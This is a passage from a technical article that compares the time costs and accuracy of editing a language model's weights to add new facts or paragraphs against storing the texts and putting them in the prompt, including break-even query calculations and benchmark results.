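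Li and colleagues tested RLEdit only on short facts, so its speed and accuracy may not carry over to paragraphs. The gradient for a 120-token answer combines contributions from many tokens, which makes the network's task harder. Deng and colleagues did test MEND on paragraphs, one edit at a time, and measured a ROUGE-L of 44.1 on UnKEBench, about the same as ROME's and less than half of UnKE's.

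## When is it cheaper to leave the weights alone?

A model's owner can also store a new text outside the model and put it in the prompt for questions that depend on it. Storing the text takes almost no time, but every later question takes longer to answer. Editing the weights takes seconds or minutes but doesn't slow down later answers. With the delays researchers have measured, a 20-second edit saves time only after roughly 20 to 180 questions. Stored text also gives more accurate answers in most published comparisons, although these leave out the best weight-editing methods.

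### How stored text gets into the prompt

In plain retrieval, a small model turns the question and each stored text into vectors and picks the texts whose vectors are closest to the question's. The main model then answers with those texts in its prompt. SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), the text-based method that Ren and colleagues tested, first shows the model the closest facts and has it pick the relevant one, or reply that none is relevant, before it answers.

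IKE (In-Context Knowledge Editing, 2023) puts worked examples in the prompt along with the new fact. Some show a model repeating a new fact, some show it using the fact to answer a reworded question, and others show it keeping its old answer to an unrelated question.

Fu and colleagues' method, CoT2Edit, trains a model to use such notes. Other language models write step-by-step solutions to questions about changed facts and paragraphs. The model learns the format from about 2,000 of these solutions. Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 generated problems then rewards it for correct, properly formatted answers. The owner can then add new texts to the store without further training.

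CoT2Edit's training takes at most four hours. For Llama3-8B, Fu and colleagues list about two hours on eight GPUs, or 16 GPU-hours, the same GPU time as 2,880 edits of 20 seconds each. The training also changes the weights once, which has some side effects. On ZsRE, CoT2Edit scored 73.1 per cent for locality, while IKE scored 100.

### Edit time and query time together

He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, compared the time per edit and time per query of a dozen editing methods and SCR. No method was fastest on both. In a follow-up, Ren and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, reported these times for short facts on Llama-3.1-8B. AlphaEdit took 14.07 seconds per edit and 0.83 seconds per query. SCR took no measurable time to add a fact, but it took 1.67 seconds per query with 100 stored facts and 1.75 seconds with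 1,000.

SCR probably doubles the query time because it runs the model twice, once to choose a fact and once to answer. Reading the facts takes little time, since showing the model ten facts instead of one added less than 0.1 seconds.

Fu and colleagues found a much smaller delay. Queries took 1.60 seconds after an AlphaEdit edit, 1.71 with IKE and 1.93 with CoT2Edit. Models with edited weights should all run at the same speed, but their times ranged from 1.41 to 1.60 seconds. IKE's extra 0.11 seconds is smaller than that 0.19-second spread, so it could be noise. Each figure might also be a total for ten queries, as with the edit times in the same table.

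### The break-even number of queries

In the earlier cost formula, $n$ weight edits take $P + nE$ seconds, where $P$ is precomputation and $E$ is edit time. Stored text takes $qD$ seconds, where $q$ is the number of queries and $D$ the extra time for each. The two are equal when

$$q^* = \frac{P + nE}{D}$$

For one edit without precomputation, this is just $E/D$. These are the results for a 20-second edit, about as long as AnyEdit takes for a paragraph:

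| Stored-text method | Extra time per query | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, 1,000 stored facts | 0.92 s | 22 queries |
| SCR, 100 stored facts | 0.84 s | 24 queries |
| CoT2Edit | 0.33 s | 61 queries |
| IKE | 0.11 s | 182 queries |

If each time from Fu and colleagues covers ten queries, the last two numbers should be ten times as large. Including training would add to CoT2Edit's total time.

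The choice of editor matters just as much. Against SCR with 1,000 facts, a fine-tuning edit that takes 3.1 seconds breaks even after four queries, while a FABLE edit that takes 357 seconds breaks even after 388. MEMIT's original 40 hours of preparation would add about 157,000 queries to the break-even total, regardless of the number of edits.

These numbers give equal weight to time spent editing and time spent answering, but an owner can edit a model in the background, while users have to wait for each slower answer. Someone who cares mainly about response time might therefore edit the weights well before the break-even point.

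Many texts would never get even 22 queries. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) cites an estimate that 96.55 per cent of web pages get no visits from Google and another 1.94 per cent get one to ten a month. If questions about stored texts follow a similar pattern, only a few popular texts justify an edit.

### Longer texts and queries that don't need them

The measured delays are for short facts. For plain retrieval without SCR's second call, the extra time per query is roughly

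$$D = r + s\,a\,L$$

where $r$ is the time for the search, $s$ the share of queries that need stored text, $a$ the time to read one token and $L$ the number of tokens added. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measured 0.11 seconds for a retrieval step, within a query of 8.1 seconds. At the speed estimated earlier from AnyEdit's timings, an 8-billion-parameter model reads a token in about 0.0006 seconds, though a GPU can probably read long prompts faster.

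The table gives the total number of queries, including those that don't need the text, before a 20-second edit breaks even:

| Tokens added to the prompt | All queries need the text | One in 10 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 110 | 171 | 181 |
| 458 | 52 | 145 | 177 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 49 | 143 |

The last row is typical of a prompt with several retrieved passages. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), systems that searched once used between 4,900 and 6,500 tokens per question, almost regardless of how many documents they searched.

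When few queries need the text, the search causes most of the delay. All the stored texts share that search, so these totals would be 1,000 times larger for an owner with 1,000 texts. For an owner who already runs a search for other documents, the only added delay is from reading the text. If one query in 100 needs a 120-token text, the break-even point then rises from 181 queries to about 28,000.

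Skipping unnecessary retrieval can also save time, but perhaps not much. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that adding retrieved text almost doubled GPT-J's response time, while skipping unnecessary retrieval saved at most 9 per cent.

The table keeps the edit time at 20 seconds, but longer texts take longer to edit. Counting operations avoids this problem. By the earlier estimates, using FT-UKE to edit a 120-token paragraph into the model takes as many operations as reading the paragraph about 58 times, and using AnyEdit takes as many as reading it about 130 times. For fine-tuning, the operations for editing and reading both grow roughly in proportion to the text's length, so length hardly affects the ratio between them.

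*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* gives a much lower break-even of two queries per document. It trains a small LoRA add-on for each document, which takes about as much computation as processing the document 12 times. The break-even of two assumes that the model then avoids reading six retrieved documents per query. The experiments retrieve only three, which would raise the break-even to four, and it would be 12 if a query needed just one document.

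### Is stored text more accurate?

He and colleagues made a long series of edits to each model, let it answer freely and had a larger model judge the answers. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B on ZsRE. The last column covers questions that require reasoning from the new fact or recognising its subject under another name.

| Method | Original question | Reworded question | Unrelated question | Using the new fact |
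|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| IKE | 95.9 | 97.7 | 4.7 | 52.4 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

The methods differ most in how well the model uses the new fact, where both text-based methods beat AlphaEdit by more than 37 points. IKE has an unfair advantage because the researchers gave it the right fact for each question, while SCR had to find it.

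Stored text also did better with events described in several statements. After a series of edits to the same model, SCR answered 53.0 per cent of questions about the events correctly and AlphaEdit answered 14.2 per cent. However, GPT-4o had split the text into separate facts for the weight editors, so this did not test paragraph editing. On UnKEBench, where the edit used the paragraph itself, putting the text in the prompt also gave a far higher FactScore than UnKE.

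Both benchmarks used FT-L, the fine-tuning baseline with the faulty loss, and neither included FT-UKE. They also emphasised long series of edits, which damage models more than batches do. For single edits, stored text doesn't always perform better. Ren and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B answered 68.5 per cent of the original questions correctly with ROME and only 49.3 per cent with SCR, although it did better with SCR on reworded questions and at using the facts.

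Fu and colleagues report even more lopsided results for paragraphs. On AKEW's CounterFact texts with Llama3-8B, CoT2Edit got 93.6 per cent right, IKE 75.0 and every weight editor zero. They attribute the zeros to weight editors handling only structured facts, but the comparison left out AnyEdit and FT-UKE, which can write these same paragraphs into a model's weights. The results are better evidence that training helps a model use notes, because CoT2Edit scored only 50.4 per cent without its training.

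The largest test used real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) collected 506,035 question-answer pairs covering five months of changes. They found that editing methods performed poorly at this scale and that retrieval, or continued fine-tuning combined with model merging, could do better. Making 506,035 separate edits at 20 seconds each would take 117 days on one GPU.

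### Is there a theoretical limit on weight editing?

Ren and colleagues extend their argument about fragile directions from one edit to a series. After $T$ edits, they estimate the relative change in the weakest direction, the one in which hidden states normally vary least, as

$$R^{(T)} \approx T\,R^{(1)}$$

where $R^{(1)}$ is the average change from one edit. This assumes that each edit is small, that the directions stay fixed, and that all the edits push the same way. If the pushes were random, 1,000 edits would typically cause about 32 times the change from one edit, not 1,000 times.

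Their measurements show that the weak directions drift quickly during a series of edits, so the second assumption soon fails. They argue that this makes the damage worse in practice, but that can't be established from the formula. They describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis, not a conclusive result.

Their data also suggest that a large relative change can be harmless. After one AlphaEdit edit to a reasoning model, the change exceeded normal variation in 4,095 of 4,096 directions in every layer they list from 5 to 30. But after 100 AlphaEdit edits, the model still averaged 53.1 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 53.5 before editing. In layers 10 to 25, the average changes were identical to three digits for AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME, even though 100 ROME edits reduced the mathematics score to zero. The measure therefore can't be used to predict which of these editors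 will ruin a model. The accuracy results are a better reason than the theory to use stored text.

### Reasons to edit the weights anyway

The clearest reason to edit the weights is that the model has to work without a retrieval system, for example when the owner distributes it as a single file. SCR needs a store of texts, a second model for searching and software to connect them. None of these papers measures the cost of building and maintaining such a system, so the break-even calculation leaves it out. But many customers can only send prompts to a company's model, so they can't edit its weights.

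Retrieval can also fail to find the right text. When SCR retrieved three facts per question, its accuracy fell from 95 to 86 per cent as the store grew from 100 to 1,000 facts. Retrieval also changes answers to unrelated questions, presumably by adding irrelevant facts. After a series of updates, only 46 per cent of SCR's answers to such questions exactly matched the original model's. AlphaEdit, the weight editor that the researchers tested, did worse, preserving just 1.3 per cent of the original answers and getting fewer of the edited facts right.

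More thorough searching can take much more computation. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, an agent that explored files scored 77.4, compared with 74.7 for a simple keyword search, but it used 39 times as many tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, reading the 226,000 tokens the agent used for one question would take about as many operations as making 14 edits with AnyEdit.

Limited context is a weaker reason to edit the weights, because retrieval has to fit only a few relevant texts into the prompt. *Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (2025) reports that storing documents as weights shortens the prompt to the question alone. But in the same paper, storing separate document weights for a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 18.66 gigabytes, about six times the size of the model at 16 bits per weight.

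An owner can also combine retrieval with weight changes, but letting the changes build up can damage the model. Adding SCR's retrieval to a model with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits gave 85.3 per cent on the original questions, about the same as SCR alone, but the combination scored about 17 points below SCR's 46.3 on using the facts. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* avoids this damage by loading a document's add-on only when a question needs it. On HotpotQA, which tests combining facts from several passages, Llama3-8B scored 22.8 with the text in the prompt, 35.6 with the add-ons and 45.6 with both. Both add-on scores also benefit from training on generated questions about each document.

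*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) describes a related method, RILKE, which adjusts hidden states while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The paper reports that RILKE uses less than half as much memory as UnKE and adds a negligible delay to each query. With a delay that small, the break-even calculation would depend almost entirely on how long RILKE takes to learn each text.
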